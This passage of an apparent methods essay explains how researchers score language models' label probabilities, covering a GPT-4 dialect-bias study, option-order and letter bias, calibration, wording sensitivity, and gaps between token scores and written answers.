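They did this "to increase stability", and an invented example shows why it helps. Suppose "lazy" has a probability of 0.20 after one AAE tweet and 0.10 after its translation. For a second pair, "lazy" is missing from both lists and its true probability is 0.0001 in each dialect, but its equal share happens to be 0.0025 for AAE and 0.0005 for SAE.

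| Method | Score with true values | Score with equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two log ratios | 0.35 | 1.15 |
| Logarithm of the summed probabilities | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The filled-in values more than triple the first score. They barely change the second, because they are tiny compared with 0.20 and 0.10. But texts where an adjective is very likely dominate the sum in the second score, so it makes less use of the pairing.

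By this method, the five adjectives GPT-4 associated most strongly with AAE were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompts named Black people directly and included no tweet, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Hofmann and colleagues call the first kind of association covert and the second overt.

Confining the output to the adjectives also changes what the score measures. Suppose an adjective has a probability of 0.010 after both versions of a tweet, but the 37 adjectives together have a probability of 0.05 after the AAE version and 0.10 after the SAE version. The ordinary log ratio is zero. When the adjectives' probabilities must add up to 1, this adjective has 0.20 after AAE and 0.10 after SAE, so its score is 0.69. GPT-4's scores therefore measure which adjectives became more likely after AAE, relative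 to the other adjectives, and their size isn't directly comparable with that of the other models' scores.

### Whether an adjective's popularity cancels

Some adjectives are more likely than others whatever the tweet says. One way to correct for this is to divide each probability by π(x), the probability of the adjective x in a neutral context. In the association score, the correction makes no difference:

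log [ Σ p(x | AAE text) / π(x) ] − log [ Σ p(x | SAE text) / π(x) ] = log [ Σ p(x | AAE text) / Σ p(x | SAE text) ]

Since π(x) is the same for every text, it factors out of both sums and cancels. It also cancels in the averaged version of the score. A common word and a rare one get equal scores if AAE doubles the probability of both.

That proof needs the actual probabilities, so it fails under the equal-share assumption. In the invented example below, three adjectives are each twice as likely after an AAE tweet as after its translation. The five listed adjectives total 0.92 in both dialects, so the assumption gives each missing adjective 0.0025 in both.

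| Adjective | True probability after AAE | True probability after SAE | On which lists | True score | Score with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.040 | 0.020 | Both | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Less common | 0.012 | 0.006 | AAE only | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Rare | 0.002 | 0.001 | Neither | 0.69 | 0.00 |

The scores now depend on the adjectives' popularity. The rare adjective loses its association and scores zero, as would every other adjective missing from both lists. The less common adjective scores highest because its popularity raises the numerator of the ratio but not the filled-in denominator.

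Hofmann and colleagues argue that the method works for the few top-ranked adjectives, because equal sharing has the least effect on extreme scores. The second row shows that equal sharing can also create an extreme score. But it probably didn't produce GPT-4's negative associations, because "aggressive", "rude" and "suspicious" were also in the top five for GPT-3.5, for which the researchers had all 37 probabilities. The exact order of GPT-4's adjectives is less certain. Recalculating it with upper and lower limits on the missing probabilities would show how much it depends on equal sharing.

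### The trial experiments

The researchers also described hypothetical trials in which a tweet was the defendant's only statement. In one experiment, the defendant was accused of an unspecified crime, and the labels were "acquitted" and "convicted". In the other, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the labels were "life" and "death". With logit bias, both labels were always among the five returned tokens, so these results don't rely on equal sharing.

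This experiment compares two labels after the same text, so differences in how probable the labels are in general don't cancel. The researchers therefore divided each label's probability by its probability when the prompt contained no tweet, and took the label with the higher result as the decision. Suppose a model gives "convicted" 0.70 and "acquitted" 0.30 after a tweet, but 0.80 and 0.20 without one. The corrected values are 0.875 and 1.5, so the case counts as an acquittal, even though the model would have written "convicted".

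The table gives the results, along with those of a similar experiment that asked whether the speaker's IQ was high or low.

| Decision | GPT-4, AAE | GPT-4, SAE | All models, AAE | All models, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convicted | 49.8% | 35.3% | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentenced to death | 10.5% | 6.2% | 27.7% | 22.8% |
| Low IQ | 94.5% | 83.0% | 67.0% | 60.3% |

GPT-4's differences are statistically significant in all three experiments, though the evidence is weakest for death sentences. Because of the correction, 49.8% is the share of AAE cases in which conviction was more likely, relative to acquittal, with the statement than without it. It isn't how often GPT-4 would have written "convicted". The comparison between dialects is still fair because both have the same baseline.

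Hofmann and colleagues decided against having the models write their verdicts, partly because some models would have needed jailbreaking, meaning prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. So the trials measure a preference between two words, one of which a model might never have written if it could answer freely.

### Analyses without GPT-4

Five probabilities were enough to find the top adjectives and occupations but not to rank the rest, so Hofmann and colleagues left GPT-4 out of the analyses below.

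| Analysis | What it required |
|---|---|
| Agreement with human stereotypes recorded between 1933 and 2012 | A ranking of all 37 adjectives |
| Whether less favourable adjectives rank higher overall | A ranking of all 37 adjectives |
| Consistency across prompts and between the two sets of tweets | Scores for all 37 adjectives |
| Average association with 84 occupations, and its relation to their prestige | Scores for all 84 occupations |
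| Whether larger models, or texts with more AAE features, show stronger stereotypes | Scores for all 37 adjectives |
| How well models predict AAE text | Input-token probabilities |

The other models are therefore the source of one of the study's best-known findings, that models' covert stereotypes most resemble those Americans held before the civil rights movement. The researchers also used only GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, three families of older open models, to test whether any dialect, or any departure from standard spelling and grammar, would have the same effect as AAE.

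### Running the procedure on current models

The published adjective procedure no longer works on OpenAI's models because it needs log-probabilities that reflect the logit bias, which OpenAI stopped returning in March 2024. Words such as "a" and "very" could now fill most of the returned list. Sharing the unlisted probability equally among the unlisted adjectives would also be wrong, because some of it would belong to other words.

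An evaluator could adapt the method for the GPT-6 models that allow log-probabilities with reasoning switched off. The evaluator would list the 37 adjectives in the prompt, ask for one of them, request 20 candidates and check the coverage. At least 17 adjectives would still be missing, and listing them all in the prompt changes the original question.

The trial experiments are easier to adapt. If the prompt names both outcomes, both will probably appear in a list of 20. A model that tends to refuse will have low coverage. Neither version works on GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude models, which return no log-probabilities.

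### Replications with written answers

Later researchers have often had models write their judgements, which also works with closed models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same 2,019 pairs and asked two open models and a small closed OpenAI model to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. All three rated the SAE versions more favourably overall, and the gap generally grew when a model saw both versions together.

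For LLaMA-3.1-8B, one of the open models, they also calculated log ratios for each rating and found differences between the dialects even on traits where the written ratings were similar.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) collected 144,402 answers from 19 models about 35 pairs of texts, repeating each yes-or-no question up to 50 times. Each pair had the same content in AAE and SAE, and the main test compared how often the models answered yes to each version. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) used a similar design with 15 pairs to test Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open models.

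The pattern extends beyond American English. According to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025), GPT-5 and other models rate speakers of German dialects less favourably than speakers of Standard German. In the underlying study, *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), rewording the prompt for Llama-3.1 70B did not change the direction of the bias. Those prompts showed a standard writer and a dialect writer together, which may have enlarged the effect, given Kondapally and colleagues' findings.

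### Disagreements and criticism

The contrast between negative covert and positive overt associations has held up less well. *Aligning to What?* (2025) applied the same probing method and found negative overt associations with African Americans in every model it tested. Kondapally and colleagues found that telling a model which dialect a tweet was in often increased the bias. This doesn't directly contradict the result from Hofmann and colleagues, because they named a race instead of a dialect and showed no tweet.

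Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, question what comparing AAE with SAE can show, because the two differ in both racial identity and prestige. They added Nigerian Pidgin and the more prestigious Nigerian Standard English, and scored adjectives about tenants, neighbours and roommates in ten open models. Relative to SAE, negative adjectives scored on average 0.154 for AAE, 0.123 for Nigerian Pidgin and −0.167 for Nigerian Standard English. Prestige therefore seems to matter separately from nationality and race. One weakness is that a language model wrote the Nigerian versions, although two native speakers checked them.

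The same study shows that a non-zero score isn't enough to establish prejudice. When Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialect texts with trivial preferences, such as liking red or liking blue, the scores were still not zero, and those for dialect were only modestly larger. Some opposite adjectives also rose together, such as "loud" (0.349) and "quiet" (0.327) for Nigerian Pidgin in the roommate setting. The GPT-4 version of the score handles this better because it makes the adjectives' probabilities add up to 1, which removes any equal rise across all of them.

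Abdullah and Orji also found that models gave worse scores to the varieties they predicted less well, with a correlation of 0.92. Unfamiliarity with the text might explain the worse scores, but the correlation rests on only four varieties, and SAE's score is zero by definition. Hofmann and colleagues had already tested this explanation by adding random errors to SAE tweets. The three families of open models predicted the altered tweets much less accurately than AAE, yet the stereotypes were only about half as strong, at 0.048 compared with 0.097. Unfamiliarity may explain part of the effect in those models, but probably not all.

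## How label letters, order and wording move the score

The dialect study compared the probability of the same label after two different texts, so a model's constant preference for a word cancelled out. That preference doesn't cancel out when a study scores a single question. If a model gives option A 70% of the probability, part of that may come from the letter A, part from the option's place at the top of the list, and part from wording details unrelated to the choice.

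### Swapping two options

Suppose a model has to choose between two texts, X and Y. X scores 0.70 when it is labeled A and Y is labeled B. When the evaluator swaps the texts, so that X is labeled B, X's score falls to 0.40.

The simplest way to read these results is to assume that the log-odds of X over Y have two parts, a preference v for X and an advantage b for whichever option is in slot A.

X in slot A: v + b = log(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.847

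X in slot B: v − b = log(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.405

The average of the two is v = 0.22, and half the difference between them is b = 0.63. About three quarters of the apparent preference in the first prompt therefore came from the slot. A v of 0.22 converts back to a score of 0.555, which is close to a tie.

Averaging the two scores directly gives 0.55, almost the same, but the methods differ more when one score is close to 0 or 1. For scores of 0.99 and 0.40, the plain average is 0.695, while averaging the log-odds gives 0.89. The plain average estimates how often the model would pick X at temperature 1 if the order were random, while the log-odds average estimates the preference that remains after removing the slot's advantage.

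It removes that advantage completely only if b is the same size in both orders. Two prompts aren't enough to test this, because they give only two numbers for estimating two unknowns.

### The letter or the place in the list

In an ordinary list, A is always first, so a swap moves the letter and the place together. To separate them, the evaluator also has to print the letters out of order, with B above A. These are invented scores for all four arrangements:

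| X's letter | X's place | Score for X | Log-odds of X over Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| B | second | 0.40 | −0.41 |
| A | second | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| B | first | 0.46 | −0.16 |

The preference for X is 0.21, the average of all four log-odds. The advantage of the letter A is 0.50, half the difference between the average of the two A rows and the average of the two B rows. The advantage of coming first is 0.13, calculated the same way from the "first" and "second" rows.

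In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured how the accuracy of 20 models varied with the letter of the correct answer. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the standard deviation across the four letters was 5.5 percentage points. It was still 5.1 when they shuffled the letters so that each letter no longer had a fixed position. It fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option. Most of that model's bias was therefore toward particular letters rather than positions.

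The pattern didn't hold everywhere. LLaMA-30B still had a pronounced bias without letters, and in two Llama 2 models the bias grew slightly on some tests. Models trained on the same data also favoured different letters. Shuffling the letters also makes the list look odd, and gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy dropped from 67.2% to 63.9% on such lists. An evaluator who only wants to remove the bias can leave the letters in order and swap the answer texts, which cancels both parts of the bias at once.

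Zheng and colleagues tried to make the model ignore the order by adding a note that the options were in random order and deserved fair consideration, but the standard deviation rose to 6.1.

### Letter and position bias in current models

Those results are from 2023, and newer models do better. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, then at C, then at D, and recorded the gap between the best and worst accuracy. The models wrote their answers at temperature zero.

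| Model | Gap when answering directly | Gap when told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 points | 5.1 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 points | 2.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 points | 1.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 points | 3.6 points |

Larger models generally had smaller gaps, but GPT-5.2's grew to 20.8 points on a smaller set of questions in Chinese, even with step-by-step thinking. DeepSeek-V4's gap on that set was 2.2 points. Li and colleagues found that models with a built-in reasoning mode had almost no gap when it was on. This is little help to evaluators who use OpenAI's log-probabilities, because OpenAI provides them only when reasoning is off.

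These gaps probably understate the problem for preference studies. Accuracy changes only when the slot changes the winning answer, and many knowledge questions have a clear winner. Questions about taste or opinion are more likely to produce near-ties, which the slot affects more. In the swap example, the advantage of 0.63 would raise a score of 0.50 to 0.65 but a score of 0.99 only to 0.995. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that removing their estimate of the letter bias mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence.

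### Averaging over more than two options

Four options have 24 possible orders, but the evaluator can rotate the texts and use only four prompts: 1234, 2341, 3412 and 4123. Each text then appears once under each letter, and the evaluator averages each text's results across the four prompts.

Rotating the options mostly preserves which option follows which. Option 2 comes directly after option 1 in three of the four orders, so if a cheap flight looks better just after an expensive one, averaging over those orders won't remove the effect. Using all 24 orders would balance it.

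Balancing the letters takes at least as many prompts as there are options, because each option has to appear under every letter. *PageRecall* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions about scientific literature, reports that the system chose D for 22 of 50 questions. The developers then asked each question in three orders and took a majority vote. Accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but the system still chose D 20 times. Three orders can't put an option in all four slots, and a majority vote discards the graded score.

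Zheng and colleagues proposed a way to avoid rotating every question, called PriDe. It estimates how much probability each letter attracts regardless of the text beside it:

1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, and ask each one in every rotation.
2. For each letter, average its log-probability over the rotations. Every text has been under every letter once, so the texts add the same amount to each letter's average.
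3. Apply softmax to the averages. The result is the letter prior for that question.
4. Average the priors over the sample.
5. Ask every other question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and rescale.

In the swap example, A had probabilities of 0.70 and 0.60 in the two orders, and B had 0.30 and 0.40. The average log-probabilities are −0.434 and −1.060, which give priors of 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B. If A has a probability of 0.80 on another question and B has 0.20, the correction lowers A's score to 0.68.

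For 1,000 questions with four options, a sample of 50 brings the total to 50 × 4 + 950 = 1,150 prompts instead of 4,000. But this method assumes that the model's preference for each letter is the same whatever the options are, and that it is the same in the sample as in the other questions. Zheng and colleagues found that priors transferred reasonably well between subjects, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different. They advise estimating the prior again when the material changes, so an evaluator who mixes factual and moral questions should use a separate sample for each.

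Step 2 is harder with a closed model because it needs a log-probability for every letter in every rotation. If D is missing from the top-k list in one rotation, the evaluator can only calculate an upper limit for D's average, and the value they fill in for the missing log-probability will affect the correction for every question.

### Calibrating with an empty question

Swapping works when a letter stands for an option, but not with labels such as "agree" and "disagree", where the word itself carries the meaning. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, measured the bias by giving GPT-3 two film reviews labelled "Negative" and "Positive", then "N/A" in place of a third. An unbiased model would have split its probability evenly between the two labels, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

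The correction divides each label's probability by its probability after the empty prompt, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If a real review gets 0.70 for "Positive", the division gives 0.70 / 0.618 = 1.13 for "Positive" and 0.30 / 0.382 = 0.79 for the other label, so the corrected score for "Positive" is 0.59. The correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at sorting news articles from 43.9% to 73.9% when the prompt had no examples.

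Part of the bias came from how common the labels are in ordinary text. On a test with equal numbers of items in 14 categories, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Another part came from the examples in the prompt, because GPT-3 tended to repeat labels that appeared often in the examples or near the end of the prompt. Reversing the order of two examples cut the accuracy of a smaller version of GPT-3 on film reviews from 88.5% to 51.3%. Examples still bias small models. In tests by Li and colleagues, adding five examples to the prompt raised Qwen3-1.7B's position gap from 15.3 to 56.9 points. The evaluator therefore has to recalculate the correction whenever the examples or the format change.

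The choice of empty text also affects accuracy after calibration. On film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration. Calibrating with "the" as the empty text raised it to 69.1%, and calibrating with "the man." raised it to 79.4%. Zhao and colleagues averaged over three empty texts to reduce this dependence.

An input that looks empty can also carry information. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a task where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" in both places, the model leans towards yes, perhaps because the two texts match. A chat model asked whether it agrees with "N/A" may instead reply that the statement is missing, which would leave the two labels with very low coverage.

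A more natural version of this test for choices between options is to offer the same option twice. Four of the sixteen flight questions in Mohammadi's study did this, with two flights at the same price and travel time. Any score other than 0.50 on these questions is an advantage or disadvantage for slot A, but it doesn't show whether the letter or the position causes it.

Calibration divides the label probabilities by those from an empty prompt. It can't remove a bias that depends on the content, because the empty prompt has no content. It can also remove from the score a tendency that users will encounter in practice, such as agreeing with whatever they say.

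### One answer, several spellings

A label can also score low because some of the probability goes to other wordings of the same answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option on the list is "Whirlpool bath", but a model that continues text gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", which isn't on the list. Similarly, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

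Adding up the probabilities of a label's variants with capital letters and leading spaces, as in the procedure for top-k lists, doesn't count the probability that goes to synonyms, because they are different words. In an invented example, a model continues "This person is" with "lazy" at probability 0.10, "idle" at 0.08 and "diligent" at 0.12. If the labels are "lazy" and "diligent", "lazy" scores 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.12) = 0.45, although "lazy" and "idle" together have a probability of 0.18, which is more than "diligent" has.

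Holtzman and colleagues divide each answer's probability by its probability after a short neutral prompt from the same kind of task. If "lazy" has probability 0.10 after the question and 0.02 after the neutral prompt, and "diligent" has 0.12 and 0.03, the ratios are 5 and 4. The score for "lazy" becomes 5/(5 + 4), or 0.56. This method uses the same arithmetic as calibration with an empty question, but its purpose is to compensate for unusual phrasing.

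They tested their explanation by reversing the question. GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 as the reason a bar closed, and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. They then put each reason in the prompt and scored "the bar closed" instead. Its log-probability was about −12 with either reason, because the scored words were the same.

The division raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science test, from 33.2% to 58.0%. On the easier questions of ARC, another science test, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the correct answers there are often stock phrases, which the division penalises for being common.

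With a closed model, an evaluator can use this correction only if the label appears in the top-k list after both prompts, and cannot run the reversed test because it scores supplied text. Listing the options in the prompt and asking for a letter avoids most of the competition between synonyms but introduces letter bias, much of which can be removed by swapping the options.

### Wording that leaves the choice unchanged

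Neither swaps nor calibration correct for the effects of the rest of the prompt. The November 2026 version of Mohammadi's working paper tests four open-weight models: Qwen 3.8 27B, Muse Glimmer, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 12B. In its main example, Flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, and Flight B costs $350 and takes two hours.

Adding four invisible characters after the question raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531, which changed its more likely answer. Adding a fifth brought the probability to exactly 0.500. Adding five blank lines lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability from 0.915 to 0.593, which left its more likely answer unchanged. In log-odds, Gemma's change was 2.0, over five times Muse Glimmer's change of 0.37 with four characters.

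Mohammadi picked these two cases because they show the effect clearly, but it also appeared in others. In three of the four models, adding blank lines changed the log-odds on all sixteen flight questions. Those three models gave almost exactly the same log-odds whenever he repeated a prompt, so variation between identical requests doesn't explain the changes. Repeating a prompt can't reveal the effect, because the wording stays the same.

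A score near zero or one can barely change even when the log-odds change a lot. Gemma 4 31B never gave the cheaper flight a probability above 0.001, yet blank lines moved the log-odds of choosing it over a range of 5.19.

The prices affected the models' answers. On the ten questions where one flight was better in some respect and worse in none, every model gave that flight a probability above 0.9. Small changes in wording are most likely to change the answer when the options involve a trade-off, which is also when a graded score is most useful.

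Wording can also reverse the effect that a study sets out to measure. Mohammadi added "only" before "$200", a cue that should make the price seem small. With the original wording, the cue raised Muse Glimmer's probability for the cheaper flight. He then tested every combination of ten small edits, such as changing "Flight" to "Option" or a comma to a semicolon, which gave 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the question. The cue raised the probability in 347 versions, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248.

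Some of the other models were more consistent. On the same question, the cue lowered the cheaper flight's probability in 1,021 of the 1,024 versions for Gemma 4 31B and in 994 for Gemma 4 12B. This is the opposite of the effect the cue should have, but it hardly depends on the wording.

Closed models can also be sensitive to wording. Montero-Porras and colleagues ran games on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and other models, and presented the pre-filled number in four ways. One told the model to "select whatever number you prefer", and another began "The system suggests". The same model could give the pre-filled number a high probability under one wording and almost none under another. Part of this difference may be a reasonable response to what the sentences mean, since a suggestion is a kind of advice.

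### Dividing the effect among the changes

When several details of a prompt change together, their effects may depend on one another. Raising Flight A's price by $150 moved Muse Glimmer's log-odds for that flight by −3.25 with the original wording, but by −2.50 once all ten edits were in place. Mohammadi handles this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors:

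1. List the changes, here the ten edits and the price rise.
2. Get the log-odds for every combination of changes. With eleven changes, that is 2¹¹ = 2,048 prompts.
3. For every order in which someone could make the changes, note how far each one moves the log-odds when its turn comes.
4. Average each change's movements over all the orders.

If the ten edits count as one change, there are only two orders in which to make the changes. The price rise comes first in one and last in the other, so its Shapley value is the average of −3.25 and −2.50, or about −2.88. Shapley values always add up to the combined effect of all the changes.

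Mohammadi ran this test on all sixteen flight questions, raising Flight A's price in eight and lowering it in the other eight. Counted separately, the ten edits together had more influence than the price change on half of the questions for Qwen and Muse Glimmer. For the two Gemma models, the price change had more influence than the ten edits together on three quarters of the questions.

A Shapley value averages an edit's effect over different orders of making the edits, so it can hide effects that cancel. Putting both flights on one line raised Muse Glimmer's log-odds by 0.38 when it was the only edit and lowered them by 0.38 when it was the last of ten, but its Shapley value was −0.08. Mohammadi therefore also reports each edit's effect when it is made first and when it is made last.

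The earlier finding about the "B" in the answer instruction came from applying this method to the words of a single prompt, which can cost far more:

| Test of one question | Prompts |
|---|---|
| One change, with and without | 2 |
| Four prices and times, with all other words as one piece | 32 |
| Ten groups of words | 1,024 |
| Ten edits and a price change | 2,048 |
| All 49 pieces of the flight question, in 1,000 random orders | 50,000 |

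Grouping words reduces the number of prompts needed but changes the result. For Qwen, the prices and travel times received a median of 19.1% of the credit when every word was separate, and 64.7% when all the other words were grouped together. Such a percentage means little unless the researcher states how the words were grouped.

The audit shows what moved the score but doesn't correct the score. On a closed service, it needs only the log-probabilities of A and B, which are usually both in the top-k list. However, it takes 2,048 requests for one question, more than most researchers can justify in a study. Changing one detail at a time is a reasonable first check.

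### How many prompts an estimate needs

To correct for wording, an evaluator can write several equivalent versions of the question and average the log-odds. The number required depends on how much the versions disagree and how precise the result has to be. If s is the standard deviation of the log-odds across versions, a 95% margin of error of m takes about

n = (1.96 × s / m)²

versions. Mohammadi's results give a rough idea of s. If his ten edits acted independently and each version used a random half of them, their typical sizes on the flight questions would imply an s of about 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the model. The table uses 0.4. The request counts include both orders of two options, or all four rotations of four.

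| Margin of error in log-odds | Wordings | Requests, two options | Requests, four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 62 | 124 | 248 |

Sixteen wordings, each in both orders, is a sensible starting point for a two-option question. The evaluator would need about 13 wordings to tell the swap example's preference of 0.22 from zero, but only a handful for a preference of 2. Since s varies by model and question, the evaluator should estimate it from the first few wordings and add more wordings if the margin is too wide.

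A study with a small budget should test option order first. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, gave four older open models questions with typos, swapped words or reordered options. Reordering the options changed the answers most in every model. For typos and swapped words, they used four altered versions of each question, each in five option orders, which made 20 prompts per question for each type of change.

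With a fixed number of requests, it is better to send many wordings once each than to repeat a few, because this averages out variation between wordings as well as variation between repeated requests. Studies that compare two conditions also need several wordings. The comparison cancels a constant preference for a label, but the effect of "only" still changed direction. The evaluator should use the same wordings in both conditions and calculate the difference for each one.

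An average over wordings reflects only the wordings included, so the evaluator has to decide which ones count as equivalent. Mohammadi left out "would you choose" as a replacement for "do you prefer" because it arguably changes the question. Evaluators should make these decisions before seeing any scores. Otherwise, they could try many wordings and keep only those that give the result they want. Reporting how many wordings favoured each option, along with the average, lets readers see whether the preference holds across wordings.

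## Whether the score reflects the model's answers and preferences

A precise, repeatable label score can still differ from the answer the model writes. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) show a chat model whose most likely option letter at the first token is "C", although it chooses A in its written reply. Even when the letter and the reply agree, a score of 0.99 could mean that the model nearly always gives that answer, that the answer is probably correct, that most people give it, or that the model prefers it.

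### The top label and the written answer

Wang, Ma and colleagues tested six open chat models from 2023: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral. They asked 414 survey questions about public issues, each in ten option orders, at temperature zero. For every question, they recorded which option letter was the most probable first token and which option the full reply gave. To identify the option in each reply, they labelled 2,070 replies by hand and trained a classifier, which was right on 99% of the replies held back for testing.

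The most probable option letter disagreed with the model's written reply in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused much of the disagreement, though many mismatches had other causes. The smallest model refused about half the questions, but the researchers could still rank its option letters by probability.

The researchers also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and told them to "only give a single letter". The table adds a result for Gemma 7B from *Look at the Text*, a follow-up by Wang and colleagues that used the same instruction.

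| Model | Letter and reply disagree | Accuracy of top letter | Accuracy of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

Gemma usually opened with "Answer:", so its answer letter was the third token, and the Llama 2 models always opened with a space token. *Look at the Text* therefore also scored the letters at those later positions. This made the highest-scoring letter slightly more stable when the researchers altered the questions, but the written answer was still more stable.

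At temperature zero, a mismatch can arise in only two ways. The most likely token may not be a label, as with "Sure" or "I", which an evaluator can catch by checking the coverage. Or the token may look like a label but be an ordinary word, as in "A possible answer could be C", which an evaluator can catch by reading the reply.

The usual procedure for closed services avoids most of this, because the evaluator generates a reply and reads the log-probabilities where the label appears. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, used GPT-4o this way and consistently found the answer letters among the 20 candidates. At temperature zero, the written letter was necessarily the most probable one.

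At higher temperatures, some disagreement between the score and the written reply is normal. A model that gives A 0.70 and B 0.30 will write B in about three replies out of ten, which is consistent with the score. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), a study of how to measure misgendering, derives the lowest possible rate of disagreement from how dominant the most likely token is.

Blocking tokens or adding a large logit bias makes the model's written answer agree with the score, but only by hiding replies such as the refusals that Wang, Ma and colleagues counted.

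### Labels the model was not about to write

Newer models can fail in similar ways. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, tested nine open models, including four sizes of Qwen3. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. They then asked the model to predict how many of 100 readers would get the question right, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. In one case, Qwen3-4B answered the quoted question first, writing "A" and then its forecast, "50", on the next line.

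A program that scores the first token would look for the five numbers there. Together they had a probability of about five in a trillion, nearly all of it on "5", the first digit of "50". Rescaling would turn that into a score of 0.98 for "50". Because "5" was the fifth most likely token, even a short top-k list would have included it, so only the low coverage would indicate a problem.

Across 240 passages, the researchers compared these forecasts with whether a reader, played by the same model, answered correctly. For three Qwen3 models, a correct reader had a 0.49 chance of getting a higher forecast than an incorrect one, which is no better than guessing. When the researchers began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", this chance rose to 0.62. The forecasts were still poor as probabilities, because a constant forecast of 50% would have had a slightly smaller squared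 error.

A score can still be useful when coverage is low. Guo and colleagues also examined lm-polygraph, a software package that can estimate a model's confidence by asking it whether its answer is true or false. On trivia questions, "True" and "False" together typically had less than one ten-millionth of the probability, because the Qwen3 models usually began their replies with the option labels printed beside those words. But when they scored each answer by the share of this combined probability that went to "True", a correct answer had a 0.86 chance of scoring higher than a wrong one.

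The researchers could tell which of the two scores was useful because both tasks had known outcomes. An evaluator has little reason to trust a low-coverage score on a question about preferences, because there is no known outcome to check it against.

### Whether a tighter prompt closes the gap

Loose prompts and weak models may partly explain the mismatch found in the 2024 studies. In *My Answer is C*, stricter instructions reduced the mismatch on survey questions for every model except Mistral 7B v0.2. But in the MMLU results above, several models failed often even though the prompts already asked for a single letter.

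Including an example answer in the prompt can make a model's top letter a worse guide to its written answer. When one prompt showed a sample question ending in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's top letter was "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the strictest instruction, while its written answers were spread much more evenly. In five of the six models, the top letter differed from the written answer more often under this prompt than under the strictest instruction.

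An answer stem placed at the start of the model's own reply works better. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) tried this with eight open models on 14 tests, using the stem "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". For four of the models, the table shows how often the most likely token in the whole vocabulary was a valid label.

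| Model | MMLU, no stem | MMLU, with stem | Social questions, no stem | Social questions, with stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 69.6% | 99.9% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 90.9% | 99.4% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 56.5% | 53.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 35.7% | 93.3% |

The stem nearly solved the problem for Llama and Qwen, but Phi-4 still began with something else on most MMLU questions. Adding an instruction to answer only with one of the options was less reliable. It raised Gemma 2 9B's first-token accuracy on MMLU from 33.9% to 70.2% but lowered Mistral Nemo's from 65.1% to 58.1%.

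A stem can also fail completely. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) measured how open models choose a number from a range. With a stem, Mistral 7B assigned the valid numbers a total probability below 0.01%, whatever the range. For other instruction-tuned models, the total was anywhere from 0.2% to nearly 100%.

A chat service may not let an evaluator add such a stem. A field name in a schema can serve a similar purpose if the service still returns log-probabilities. Otherwise, the evaluator must rely on a clear instruction and measure the mismatch for each model and prompt.

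### Direct probabilities and prompted judgements

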